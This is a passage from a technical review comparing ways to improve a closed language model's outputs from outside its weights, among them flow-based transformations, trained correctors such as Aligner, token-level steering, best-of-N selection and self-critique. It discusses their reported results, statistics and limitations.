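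| Walker recordings | Base controller | PFM from ordinary drafts | PFM from true losers | Better of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.47 | 1.77 | 2.03 | 1.93 |
| Medium | 60.35 | 72.59 | 80.58 | 76.27 |
| Expert | 108.62 | 108.38 | 109.19 | 109.08 |
| Average | 56.81 | 60.91 | 63.93 | 62.43 |

(The main results give 108.36 for PFM on the expert data. The 108.38 here is identical to DPO's score in those results, including its standard deviation, so it is probably a copying error. The average is the same either way.)

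Starting from true losers raised the average by 3 points, almost all of it from the medium data. The runs on that data varied so much that the 8-point difference is only slightly larger than its standard error. The difference on the expert data is 0.8 points, but it is more likely to be real because those runs varied little. The test is therefore some evidence that source mismatch does harm, but it doesn't establish how much.

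Kim and colleagues also report that starting the flow from true losers did better than choosing the better of two sequences, and suggest that flow matching can improve on exhaustive search. Their theory predicts a tie, because the flow's target is the better of two sequences. The 1.5-point difference has a standard error of about 1.2, so it may be chance. A user who can identify the loser can also identify the winner, and could use that instead of running the flow.

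They attribute PFM's small gain on expert data to source mismatch, arguing that an ordinary draft from a nearly optimal generator has almost no chance of being a loser. This can't be right as stated, because half of the drafts in the pairs are losers however good the generator is. A simpler explanation is that near-expert behaviour left little to improve. DPO gained only 2.6 points on the expert data, compared with 5.1 on the medium data.

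### No closed generator and no human judge

Kim and colleagues introduce Preference Flow Matching (PFM) as a way to align closed models such as GPT-4, but their experiments use GPT-4 only as a judge. They tested PFM on generators they could retrain, which was sensible because they couldn't otherwise have compared it with fine-tuning. PFM itself used only the generators' finished outputs.

The experiments leave open whether PFM would still help with the kind of output people buy from a closed model. A digit is either recognisable or not, and a film review can be made more positive without getting anything else right, but a reply to a hotel guest has to keep the facts, answer the complaint and suit the manager's taste all at once. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that long texts are a problem for the current design, because it has to fit every text into a list of fixed length.

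The preference labels were also unusually clean, because they came from the simulator's true reward or from classifiers that gave consistent answers. A person comparing the same two outputs may choose differently on different days. PFM's claimed robustness to noisy preferences would matter most with labels like these, but none of the experiments tests it.

### A later version that stays closer to the original

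PFM's network keeps no record of where a path started, and its user can't choose how far to move an output. *Counterfactual Transport Flows for Offline Conservative Trajectory Refinement* (Krieger, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems with a related method for robot recordings. The method is meant to turn a low-scoring recording into a better version that is still recognisably the same attempt.

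Their method differs from PFM in three ways. First, it chooses pairs by similarity and recorded returns instead of using a judge. An autoencoder turns each stretch of a recording into a list of numbers, and the method pairs each stretch with a nearby one whose return is higher by at least a fixed margin. Second, the network receives the starting point as an extra input, as in *Augmented Bridge Matching*. Third, the user can stop the flow at any time $\alpha$ from 0, which changes nothing, to 1, which runs the flow to the end. A hotel manager with a similar setting could ask for a light edit of a good draft and a heavier edit of a bad one.

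Krieger and colleagues tested the method on AntMaze, in which a four-legged robot finds its way through a maze, and on MuJoCo tasks with the half-cheetah. They compared it with replacing the recording by a better one from the dataset, and with a flow trained on pairs that didn't have to be close together. The table gives the predicted gain in return, and the distance moved in the autoencoder's numbers:

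| Method | AntMaze gain | Distance | MuJoCo gain | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow with nearby pairs | +69.4 | 27.0 | +1,180 | 31.4 |
| Flow with non-local pairs | −11.5 | 57.3 | −211 | 52.1 |
| Replace with the nearest better recording | +62.5 | 38.7 | +1,050 | 42.5 |
| Replace with a random better recording | +117.5 | 62.5 | +1,820 | 68.2 |

The flow with nearby pairs raised the score more than replacing the original attempt with the nearest better recording, and it changed the attempt less. Replacing the attempt with a random better recording raised the score most, but that recording had little to do with the original. Replacement is the better option here for someone who only wants a high score. The flow is useful when the original contains something worth keeping.

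The loss from non-local pairs is a reason for caution about pairs with little in common, such as two reviews of different films. It doesn't show that PFM's own choice of pairs is harmful. PFM pairs whatever two drafts the judge happened to see, but both sequences in each of its robot pairs began from the same position, which gave them something in common that the non-local pairs lacked. Krieger and colleagues also didn't test PFM itself.

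All the gains Krieger and colleagues report are predictions from a separate network they trained to estimate the return of a recording. They never ran the improved versions in the simulator. A flow can produce a sequence that the network scores highly but that a robot couldn't physically carry out. The researchers list both feasibility and performance in the simulator as questions for future work.

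The method picks each target from among the $k$ nearest recordings, and the choice of $k$ also affected the result in ways that are hard to explain. On what appears to be the AntMaze data, the gain was 69.4 at $k = 3$, 24.4 at $k = 10$ and 8.6 at $k = 20$, but 32.3 at $k = 50$. The main results use the best of these $k$ values, and the paper gives no margins of error, so the gain of 69.4 may be somewhat inflated.

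The strength setting does work in the intended direction:

| Strength $\alpha$ | Predicted gain | Change in actions | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 8.1 | 1.25 | 5.8 |
| 0.5 | 17.4 | 1.26 | 13.2 |
| 0.75 | 27.4 | 1.33 | 22.2 |
| 1 | 69.4 | 1.46 | 27.8 |

More than half of the gain comes in the last quarter of the path, so stopping early loses much of it. By contrast, most of the change in the robot's actions is already present at $\alpha = 0.25$. The autoencoder is a likely cause. If it can't reproduce a recording exactly, even a tiny edit will change the actions more than the setting suggests. The exact zero in the first row would then mean that the team used the original recording without encoding it. The appendix lists encoding and decoding without a flow as a baseline, which would have settled the question, but the paper gives no result for it.

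### Larger generators and replications

*Diffusion Policy Improvement with Proposal-Conditioned Refinement Flows* (2026) introduces PReFlow, which also trains a flow to adjust the actions proposed by an existing controller. The adjustments are small, and a setting controls their typical size. PReFlow learns from a critic, a network that estimates how much reward an action will lead to, and needs no preference pairs. In a simple test where one proposal had several good alternatives nearby, adjustments drawn from a single bell curve settled on just one of them, and fine-tuning the whole controller neglected the two farthest away. This supports using a flow when a draft could be improved in more than one way, but it isn't a test of PFM.

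For large image generators, researchers have mostly worked on the generation process itself. In *LeapAlign*, Liang, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tune Flux, a modern flow-based image generator, with a reward model. Sending the reward signal back through every generation step takes too much memory, so they shorten the path to two steps during training. They report better images and closer agreement with the prompt than with earlier fine-tuning methods. A customer who receives only the finished picture cannot use LeapAlign or the PC-Flow method of Wang and colleagues. Nobody seems to have published a test of PFM on finished pictures from a generator of this size.

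There also appears to be no independent replication of the original experiments. Nahim and colleagues describe PFM in their survey but report no new results. In the summary *NeurIPS paper reviews 2024 #7*, Cedric (2025), a researcher at the trading firm G-Research, concludes that the experiments achieved their preference objective, but does not repeat them. Kim and colleagues have published their code, and their experiments need only one graphics card, so a replication would be inexpensive.

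## Can a transformation be learned for text?

A language model can learn to rewrite another model's answers. In one study this improved GPT-4's answers, but in a later study it made the answers of well-trained generators worse. Continuous flows like PFM suit text less well, because text can't change by arbitrarily small amounts.

### What a continuous flow does to text

A program stores each token as a number, but the numbers are only labels. If "boiler" is token 4,012 and "sorry" is token 4,014, the token halfway between them might be "violin". Replies also differ in length, which is a problem because PFM trains on the difference between winner and loser, and there is no way to subtract a 120-word reply from a 40-word one.

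*Preference Alignment with Flow Matching* gets around both problems with an autoencoder that gives every film review a code of 1,024 numbers. For the flow, the paper uses a U-Net, the same type of network as in the handwritten-digit experiment, and arranges the 1,024 numbers as a 32-by-32 picture to fit it. A U-Net works well on pictures because neighbouring pixels are related, but there is no obvious reason why neighbouring numbers in a code would be related.

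The code is the same size however long the text is, so an 80-word reply gets about 13 numbers per word, while a 90-page lease with 500 words a page gets one number for every 44 words. The decoder, the half of the autoencoder that writes the new text, has to fill in whatever the code leaves out. Even a reply that needs no change passes through the code, so it may come back with a different price or date. A reply that promises the plumber on Thursday and one that promises the plumber on Friday differ by one word, so their codes are probably close together. A small change to the code meant to warm the tone could also change the day.

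### One likely answer can't become several

PFM's flow is also deterministic, so the same draft always produces the same endpoint. This hardly matters for photographs, since a generator almost never produces the same one twice. But a language model may write an identical reply many times, especially if the reply is short.

Suppose the generator answers a complaint with a stock reply 60% of the time, and with each of four warmer replies 10% of the time. The manager prefers any warmer reply to the stock one and otherwise tosses a coin. The earlier formulas for $p_0$ and $p_1$ then give:

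| Reply | Generator | Losers | Winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock reply | 60% | 84% | 36% |
| Each of the four warmer replies | 10% | 4% | 16% |

PFM aims for the last column, where no reply has a probability above 36%. But a deterministic map $f$ sends every copy of the stock reply to the same place, so some reply will have a probability of at least 60% after the transformation. If the flow starts from true losers, that minimum rises to 84%. In general,

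$$\max_{y'} P\big(f(x,y) = y'\big) \;\ge\; \max_{y}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

More data or a better network doesn't change this. PFM adds noise around its paths during training but not when it is used. A customer could add noise to the code before running the flow, or have the decoder sample its words. Either change would make identical drafts give different rewrites.

### Flows over words and edits

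Discrete flow matching adapts the method to text by replacing the velocity with a set of rates. In a short time $h$, the current text $x_t$ turns into a different text $x$ with a probability of approximately

$$P(X_{t+h} = x \mid X_t = x_t) \approx h\, u_t(x \mid x_t)$$

The network learns the rate $u_t$ of each possible change. In the simplest version, the two texts have the same length, and each position switches from its old token to its new one at a random time. Halfway through, the text contains tokens from both.

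When two winners share a loser in PFM, the network learns the average of the two directions. A discrete flow instead learns the average of the two sets of rates, so it jumps towards each winner half the time. Its later rates depend on the words already changed, so a well-trained flow run in small steps should finish at one winner or the other.

*Edit Flows* (Havasi, Karrer and colleagues, 2025) handles texts of different lengths by using three kinds of edit: inserting, deleting or substituting a token. The network is trained on pairs of texts, aligned by adding blanks where one text has nothing to match the other. In one of the paper's examples, the best alignment turns "kitten" into "smitten" with two edits, inserting an "s" and changing "k" to "m". Lining up both words from the left would require six. The training program applies a random selection of the edits and removes the blanks, and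 the network learns to give high rates to the edits still needed and low rates to all others.

Havasi and colleagues trained models with up to 1.3 billion weights. On code, their model improved on a comparable model that fills in masked tokens by 138% in relative terms. Their flows start from random tokens or an empty text, but the mathematics also allows a flow that starts from losers and ends at winners, using the judge's pairs to match them. Nobody seems to have published such a flow.

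Several projects come close to learning such a transformation. *EvoFlows* (2026) uses an edit flow to turn a real protein sequence into another, but its purpose is protein engineering. *Preference-Based Alignment of Discrete Diffusion Models* (2025) trains on preference pairs, using a version of DPO for models that generate through random jumps, but it changes the generator's own weights.

*DELA* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to an external transformation. It is built for diffusion language models, which write by filling in masked tokens in any order and can revise words in the middle of a text. DELA keeps the language model's weights fixed and trains a small controller to edit a finished draft. At each step, the controller chooses whether to insert masked slots, delete a span, mask some existing words again, or stop. The language model then fills in the masks.

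The controller first learns from damaged text. If the training program deletes a span, for example, the right action is to insert one of the same length. Feng and colleagues then try several edits to a text, measure which brings it closest to the undamaged original, and train the controller on the resulting preferences. Finally, they train it with feedback from the tasks themselves. DELA raised scores in mathematics and coding by up to 5.5 percentage points over the same model without it.

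The option to stop helps with the source mismatch because the controller can choose to leave a good draft alone. But DELA's preferences are calculated and compare single edits, so DELA hasn't shown that such a controller can learn a person's taste in whole replies. The method also needs a diffusion language model to fill in the masks. A customer could run an open one on drafts from a closed generator, though in DELA the same model writes the draft and fills in the edits.

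### Training a corrector

A corrector works on the text directly and needs neither codes nor rates. The best-known example is Aligner. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Aligner*, trained three versions, with 2, 7 and 13 billion weights, from the open-weight models Gemma and Llama 2. Each training example consists of a question $x$, an original answer $y_o$ and a corrected answer $y_c$. The corrector $\mu_\phi$ learns to make the correction likely:

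$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ln \mu_\phi(y_c \mid y_o, x)\big]$$

The training is standard supervised fine-tuning, except that the input contains the original answer and a request to make it more helpful and harmless. Ji and colleagues needed to change only one line of ordinary training code.

They justify the loss by considering the generator and corrector as one system. The system's probability of producing $y_c$ is a sum over every possible draft, so it is at least as large as the contribution of the single draft $y_o$:

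$$\sum_{y} \mu_\phi(y_c \mid y, x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \;\ge\; \mu_\phi(y_c \mid y_o, x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_o \mid x)$$

Taking logarithms separates the two factors on the right. The generator's probability doesn't depend on the corrector's weights, so it can be left out of the training loss, and the generator can be closed. The bound is very loose, though. A 100-token draft might have a probability of $e^{-100}$, which leaves a gap of up to 100 nats. Minimizing the loss therefore makes the corrector imitate the corrections in its training data, but guarantees little about the combined system.

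A corrector can also produce different answers from the same draft. If a draft has two corrections in the training data, the corrector learns to give each about half the probability. It then samples one of them.

#### Learning to copy first

Before training the corrector on corrections, Ji and colleagues train it to return the original answer unchanged, a step they call the warm-up. This gives the corrector a default, so it then has to learn only when and how to change the answer. They tried the warm-up with 2% to 50% of their 50,000 examples and found it most useful with about 10,000 or more.

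The main dataset also contains answers that needed no correction, with the original as the target. These examples are the text equivalent of the zero-velocity examples suggested earlier for PFM and should reduce the harm a corrector does to good drafts. According to the team's analysis of the 7B version, the network's early layers determine how much to change based on the draft's quality. Adding a particular vector to the network's internal activations made the corrections larger or smaller, almost in proportion to the amount added. A customer who runs the corrector could use this to adjust how strongly it corrects, even if the generator is closed.

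#### Who wrote the corrections?

The questions came from public datasets, and the original answers from small and medium-sized open models such as Alpaca and Vicuna. GPT-4 wrote about 43% of the corrections, people about 27% and Llama2-70B-Chat about 7%. The remaining 23% may be the answers that needed no change.

GPT-4 and Llama had instructions to remove harmful content with as few changes as possible and without adding outside information. Each correction is therefore an edit of the original draft, and most differences between the two have a purpose. This makes the pairs much better training data for rewriting than pairs of independent drafts, which can also differ in incidental ways.

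Aligner doesn't learn only from preferences, because somebody had to write each correction in its training data. The corrector largely imitates GPT-4's editing. A customer who has only marked the better of two drafts doesn't have such corrections.

### How much did Aligner improve?

Ji and colleagues applied the same correctors to 11 generators without retraining them. Judges compared each rewritten answer with the original. The scores below are for the 7B corrector and give the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses, so 0 means no improvement:

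| Generator | Empathy | Reasoning | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +27.7 | +6.2 | +17.5 | +26.9 | −1.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | +25.6 | +6.8 | +8.9 | +8.2 | 0.0 |
| Claude 2 | +90.4 | +10.4 | +63.9 | +36.2 | +2.0 |
| Alpaca-7B | +99.4 | +78.7 | +36.6 | +58.9 | +11.8 |
| Llama2-70B-Chat | +95.0 | +70.1 | −0.7 | +3.3 | +9.1 |
| All 11 generators | +82.5 | +55.2 | +21.9 | +23.8 | +4.0 |

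If there were no ties, GPT-4's +17.5 for helpfulness would mean that the rewrite won about 59% of the time. Each rewrite was judged against the draft it revised, so these results can't be compared with the win rates of best-of-$N$.

The paper gives two figures for the 7B corrector's average gain in helpfulness: 68.9% in the abstract and 21.9% in the results section. The larger figure matches the average of the empathy and reasoning columns, and the smaller one matches the average of the two tests labelled helpfulness. Averaging all four tests would give about 45%. The 21.9% figure is more relevant to whether answers became more helpful, but it also needs to be interpreted with some care.

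Both helpfulness tests consist of harmful questions. In a typical prompt, the user asks where to find a brothel in Tokyo, and GPT-4 replies that it can't assist. Aligner turns this into a paragraph that explains the refusal and suggests joining a local community group. A judge may well prefer Aligner's version, but that is weak evidence of whether Aligner would improve a summary or a reply to a hotel guest.

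Longer answers may also have helped. All three closed models' answers got longer, and the largest increase in length came with the largest gain in helpfulness. GPT-4's answers grew by 61% on average, and Claude 2's more than tripled in length. Ji and colleagues argue that length can't explain the results, because corrections to the Llama 2 chat models were shorter than the originals. That is a fair point about the Llama 2 models, but it doesn't rule out an effect of length on the closed models' results.

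GPT-4 also wrote many of the corrections, produced some of the drafts and judged the results. In a blind comparison, people gave the 2B corrector similar scores. They rated GPT-4's helpfulness up by 14.0, compared with 12.5 when GPT-4 was the judge. So the improvement isn't just GPT-4's bias toward its own style, although people may favor longer refusals too.

The result on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 mostly ordinary requests, is more useful for judging strong generators. Adding the 2B corrector to GPT-4 Turbo raised its win rate from 55.0% to 58.3%, after adjusting for length. Each win rate has a standard error of roughly 1.8 points, so the gain is encouraging but could be partly chance.

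The corrector did little to improve strong generators' scores on tests of knowledge. The 7B version raised GPT-4's score by 0.1% in mathematics and 0.7% on a broad exam, compared with 12.8% in mathematics for the much weaker Llama2-7B-Chat. This is as one would expect if the small model can fix presentation but can't add knowledge that GPT-4 lacks. The corrector can also make a draft worse. In one of the paper's examples, a user is proud of building a shelf from odd parts, and the 13B corrector extends a good answer with a rambling sentence about lending an ear.

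### Small correctors with a gatekeeper

*Aligners* (Ngweta, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar method developed at about the same time. One open model, Falcon-40B, generated all the training data. Given a few examples, it wrote questions, bad answers, criticisms of those answers and improved versions. This produced more than 100,000 training examples for each of three aims: ethical, helpful and factual answers.

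Each aim has its own trained corrector and "inspector", a small classifier that scores whether an answer already meets the aim. A corrector runs only if its inspector's score is below 0.5, and the inspectors score the answer again after each correction. Drafts that are already good are therefore left unchanged, provided the inspectors score them at 0.5 or above. A customer with preference pairs could train an inspector on the preferred and rejected answers.

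The correctors were small language models, and Microsoft's Phi-2 worked best. On four relevant categories of harmful questions, answers from the base Llama-2-70B with the Phi-2 correctors beat those from the official chat version of the same model 71.5% of the time, as judged by GPT-4. The helpfulness corrector alone beat the base model's answers 83% of the time, but the factuality corrector did so only 52% of the time. Ngweta and colleagues explain the approach with a simple model in which an answer combines content, which is hard to learn, with style, which is easy. A corrector can take the content from the draft and learn only the style, but that doesn't help if the content is wrong.

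They also compared their system with the 7B Aligner. On questions like those in their own training data, the Phi-2 correctors won 60–65% of the time. On BeaverTails, a dataset from Ji's group, they won 35–39%. Each corrector did better on questions closer to its training data, so a general-purpose corrector probably won't match one trained on a customer's own prompts.

### A retest with the opposite result

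*Leveraging Importance Sampling to Detach Alignment Modules from Large Language Models* (2025) retests Aligner on stronger open generators and finds that it often does harm. The study is by researchers at People's Daily Online and the University of Science and Technology of China. They trained correctors with 1 and 3 billion weights on Anthropic-HH, a public set of preference pairs, with the rejected answer as the draft and the chosen answer as the correction. (The paper's set-up names a 3B model as the smaller corrector, but its results call it 1B.)

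The table gives length-adjusted win rates against the dataset's chosen answers, with the open model Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. "Imitation" means the generator learned from the chosen answers by supervised fine-tuning.

| Generator | Helpfulness alone | With Aligner | Harmlessness alone | With Aligner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, imitation | 57.7% | 47.8% | 66.6% | 64.8% |
| Llama 8B, DPO | 69.9% | 52.1% | 78.4% | 70.4% |
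| Qwen 14B, imitation | 57.3% | 57.5% | 67.1% | 64.9% |
| Qwen 14B, DPO | 72.1% | 59.1% | 76.4% | 66.4% |

With 300 test prompts, each figure has a standard error of less than 3 points, so the losses of 18 and 13 points in helpfulness are far too large to be due to chance. With GPT-4 as the judge, both DPO generators also showed large losses.

The study attributes the damage to source mismatch, because the corrector had learned to start from rejected answers. This explanation fits the results, since the best generators lost the most. But the experiment doesn't isolate this cause, which the researchers could have done by giving the corrector some rejected answers from the test set and checking whether it improved them.

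The choice of target is another possible explanation. The corrector learned to write answers like the chosen ones, and the test compares its output with those same answers, so a perfect imitation would score 50%. The DPO-trained generators already scored about 70%, so a corrector that imitated the chosen answers perfectly would lower their score, even without any source mismatch.

The results also suggest that the correctors kept little of what made some drafts better than others. With correction, the helpfulness gap between the two Qwen generators shrank from 15 points to less than 2, and the gap between the Llama generators shrank from 12 points to 4.

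The study comes close to the fair test proposed earlier, which is to train the same small model both to correct another model's answers and to answer alone. A 1B model trained with DPO on the same pairs scored 57.4% for helpfulness alone, compared with 52.1% for the DPO-trained 8B generator plus the 1B corrector. At 3B, the small model alone scored 61.2%, compared with 59.1% for the combination. The combination was better on harmlessness, by 11 points at 1B and 1 point at 3B. DPO and the corrector's training use the pairs differently, so the comparison isn't perfectly even, but for helpfulness the customer would have done better without the large generator.

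### Correcting one token at a time

The same study proposes the Residual Alignment Model (RAM), which uses a small model to influence each token as the generator writes it. The small model $Q_\theta$ sees the prompt and the text so far, and never receives a finished draft. RAM multiplies its probabilities by the generator's:

$$P(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; Q_\theta(y \mid x)$$

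In practice, the generator proposes several candidates for the next token, and the small model's probabilities determine which one RAM keeps. Suppose a hotel reply could begin with "We", "The" or "Sorry":

| First word | Generator | Small model | Product | RAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| We | 50% | 10% | 0.05 | 25% |
| The | 30% | 10% | 0.03 | 15% |
| Sorry | 20% | 60% | 0.12 | 60% |

(The small model assigns the remaining 20% of its probability to words the generator didn't propose.) RAM then adds the chosen word to the reply, and both models continue from there.

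The researchers present this procedure as equivalent to multiplying the probabilities of whole replies, but the two generally differ. Suppose both models give "We" and "Sorry" 50% each as the first word. After "Sorry", both give the same next word 100%, and after "We", both give the same two words 50% each. Multiplying the probabilities of whole replies gives "Sorry" a probability of 67%, but choosing one token at a time leaves it at 50%, because that procedure doesn't account for how well the models will agree later. The token-level method may still work well, but it doesn't sample from the formula above.

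The small model trains on chosen answers, with a penalty for giving a high probability to the alternatives:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{chosen}}\big[\ln Q_\theta(y \mid x)\big] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{rejected}}\big[\ln Q_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

In the study, varying $\alpha$ from 0.00001 to 0.1 made little difference. At values this small, the rejected answers have little weight, so $Q_\theta$ is close to a model trained only to imitate the preferred answers.

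RAM improved every score for all four generators in the table above, mostly by modest amounts. For the DPO-trained generators, helpfulness rose from 69.9% to 71.0% and from 72.1% to 74.5%. The largest gain was for the Qwen generator trained by imitation, from 57.3% to 64.6%. With 300 prompts, a gain of 1 or 2 points could be due to chance, but the consistency of the gains suggests that RAM at least does no harm.

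A safeguard probably contributes to this. When the KL divergence between the two models' next-token predictions exceeds 0.1 nats, RAM samples from the generator alone. In the hotel example, the divergence is about 0.91 nats, so RAM would sample the first word from the generator, and the probability of "Sorry" would stay at 20%. The safeguard prevents a poor small model from degrading a good generator's output, but it also excludes the small model where it would change the output most.

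RAM doesn't work with most closed models. The customer needs several candidates for every next token and has to return the chosen one before the generator continues. An interface that only answers complete requests doesn't allow this, and Google's newest Flash models even reject requests that contain the beginning of a reply. The safeguard also requires the generator's token probabilities, and both models must divide text into the same tokens. The researchers acknowledge that this last requirement excludes many combinations of open models, even Llama 2 with Llama 3, and that closed models rarely have a small open relative with the same vocabulary.

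### Why do the results disagree?

The two studies gave the name Aligner to correctors with very different training:

| | Ji and colleagues | The RAM retest |
|---|---|---|
| Corrections | Edits by GPT-4, people and Llama2-70B-Chat | Chosen answers from preference pairs |
| Size of corrector | 2B to 13B | 1B and 3B |
| Training | 3 passes over 50,000 examples | 1 pass over 169,000 examples |
| Learning rate | 0.00002 | 0.000001 |
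| Generators | Older models, some with little alignment | Models already trained on the same preferences |
| Comparison | With the rewrite's own draft | With the chosen answer in the dataset |

Weak training may explain some of the damage. The retest used a learning rate 20 times lower, so each training step made much smaller adjustments. Its researchers tried four rates and picked the best, but for Aligner that was the highest of the four, so an even higher rate might have worked better. They also report that their correctors tended to produce repetitive text, particularly the 1B version.

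Training on raw preference pairs sometimes works. Ji and colleagues also trained correctors on three public preference datasets, including the one in the retest, and applied them to Alpaca-7B's answers. With the retest's dataset, the corrected answers beat those of an Alpaca-7B fine-tuned with DPO by 5.6 points in helpfulness and 30.9 in harmlessness. But Alpaca-7B is a weak generator with little safety training, so its drafts probably resemble the rejected answers, and the chosen answers improve on them.

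The most likely explanation for the disagreement is therefore that the corrections differed in quality relative to the drafts. GPT-4 and paid annotators could improve on GPT-4's short refusals. The chosen answers in an old dataset could improve on Alpaca's answers, but not on those of a generator that already beat them 70% of the time. Neither study tests this explanation directly. A direct test would need one generator and several sets of corrections of different quality.

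This gives the hotel manager a reason to have staff edit drafts as well as mark them. If staff rewrite 500 of the generator's drafts, the corrector learns from the kind of drafts it will receive, and its targets are versions the hotel considers better. Marking the better of two drafts is quicker but gives the corrector a weaker target.

The strongest closed generator in these experiments is the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo. No one seems to have published a test of a trained corrector on a closed model from 2025 or 2026. The better those models' drafts are, the harder it is to find corrections that improve them. Before trying a corrector on one of these models, a customer should check whether staff can reliably improve its drafts by hand.

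## When is it better to choose among outputs or change the prompt?

If the generator sometimes writes a good reply, choosing among several drafts may be enough. If it could write one but lacks information about what the customer wants, changing the prompt is better. A transformation is most useful when nearly every draft has the same fault and no prompt fixes it.

### Choosing the best of several drafts

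Best-of-$N$ takes $N$ calls to the generator for every reply, but the hotel manager could start using it today, with another language model as the scorer and no preference pairs. It can only choose among replies the generator writes, so it can't add the hotel's own closing phrase if the generator never produces it. A transformation can add that phrase, but it can also add an offer of a refund that nobody authorised.

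Good replies that are possible but rare cause a different problem, because the scorer's mistakes then matter more. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure how well the generator covers a target distribution $\pi^*$ with the number

$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

If only one draft in 100 apologises and the target consists of just those drafts, $C$ is 100. They prove that when $C$ is at least 16, any method that learns about quality only through the scorer can fall short of the target's average reward by at least $\tfrac14\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}$, where $\varepsilon^2$ is the scorer's mean squared error on ordinary drafts. With a mean squared error of 0.01 and rewards between 0 and 1, the worst-case shortfall is 0.1 at $C = 16$ and 0.25 at $C = 100$. The bound doesn't apply to a transformation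 trained on staff edits, because the edits provide information that the scorer doesn't.

Choosing among outputs can bring large gains when the scorer is good. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested best-of-$N$ on medical and scientific questions, each with its own list of grading criteria. Small open models wrote the answers, a judge model used the criteria to choose one, and a stronger model graded it. The average gain over a single answer was 7.8 points with 4 drafts and 17.2 points with 40, so ten times as many drafts roughly doubled the gain. However, the judge used the same criteria as the grader, and few customers have such a list for every prompt.

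Scorers do much worse without that help. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Choosing the highest-scoring answer captured only 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have achieved over random choice. GPT-5 used about 20 different scores on a scale of 0 to 100, and two answers to the same prompt tied 67% of the time.

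Asking GPT-5 which of two answers was better worked much better than scoring each answer separately. On 7,000 pairs, direct comparison captured 61% of the possible improvement, while separate scoring captured 21%. The 61% is somewhat inflated because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful answer, and Landesberg found less consistent benefits with four answers. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) also reports that judges were less accurate at finding one verified answer among four to seven flawed ones than at comparing it with one alternative. The customer should therefore ask for a direct comparison, at least when choosing between two answers.

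Ji and colleagues compared Aligner with best-of-$N$ on eight open generators. Aligner's wins exceeded its losses by 13 points against best-of-five and 16 against best-of-ten, averaged over two tests of helpfulness. Ten drafts should be harder to beat than five, so the scorer was probably not selecting for what the judges valued. For the largest generator, Llama2-70B-Chat, Aligner led best-of-five by only 2 points.

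### When more drafts make the reply worse

Requesting more drafts also gives the scorer more chances to make a bad mistake. Suppose that 20% of the hotel's drafts apologise properly and 1% promise a free week's stay. The scorer mistakenly ranks the free week highest, then a proper apology, then everything else. The reply that best-of-$N$ sends then depends on $N$ as follows:

| Drafts | Proper apology | Free week |
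|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1% |
| 2 | 36% | 2% |
| 8 | 77% | 8% |
| 14 | 83% | 13% |
| 40 | 67% | 33% |

Proper apologies are most common at 14 drafts. With more drafts, the hotel gets fewer apologies and more free weeks. If a free week is much worse for the hotel than a missing apology, the manager should stop well before 14.

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove under fairly general assumptions that as $N$ grows, true quality either moves in only one direction or reverses exactly once. They compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's value. In their experiments with a small generator and imperfect reward models, quality sometimes rose and then fell while the reward models' scores kept rising. Huang and colleagues saw the same pattern in accuracy on school mathematics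 problems.

A moderate $N$ avoids most of the damage. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) proves that best-of-$N$ with a well-chosen $N$ is essentially optimal for win rate if the scorer is usually right about which of two ordinary drafts is better. Khalaf and colleagues choose $N$ using a batch of drafts that have both the scorer's rating and a trusted rating. The hotel manager could rate 200 drafts by hand and use them to calculate which replies the system would tend to send at each $N$.

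The trusted rating should not come from the same judge. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) examined best-of-16 selection among 1,920 computer programs and used tests to check which ones worked. Judges from several model families misjudged how many of the selected programs were correct, and the direction of the error depended on whether their instructions were strict or lenient. Having the judge commit to its own solution first helped, except when the judge was too weak to solve the problem.

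### Asking the generator to revise its own draft

A customer can also send the draft back to the closed generator with a request to criticise and improve it. This takes at least one more call but no training or scorer. Unlike best-of-$N$, it can produce a reply that the generator would rarely write on the first attempt.

Ji and colleagues compared this with the 7B Aligner, using the tests of harmful questions described earlier. The figures are wins minus losses against the original answers:

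| Generator | Helpfulness, self-critique | Helpfulness, Aligner | Harmlessness, self-critique | Harmlessness, Aligner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +26.6 | +17.5 | +15.3 | +26.9 |
| Llama2-13B-Chat | +15.0 | +17.8 | +11.1 | +19.5 |
| Beaver-7B | +12.8 | +15.4 | −11.6 | +9.0 |
| Alpaca2-7B | +30.1 | +36.6 | +14.4 | +58.9 |

The Aligner paper concludes that Aligner improves both helpfulness and harmlessness more than self-critique does, but on GPT-4, the only closed model in this comparison, self-critique improved helpfulness more. Aligner may have led in harmlessness because it was trained on corrections that removed harmful content, while GPT-4 had no such examples when it revised its own answers. The weaker models gained more from Aligner than from self-critique on both measures, and Beaver-7B made its answers more harmful by revising them.

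Revision can also spoil a correct answer. Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet on three difficult sets of questions. With chain-of-verification, in which a model writes and answers questions to check its draft, Claude corrected 40.8% of its wrong answers and spoiled 7.5% of its right ones. With RARR, which looks up outside evidence, it corrected 47.1% and spoiled 4.5%.

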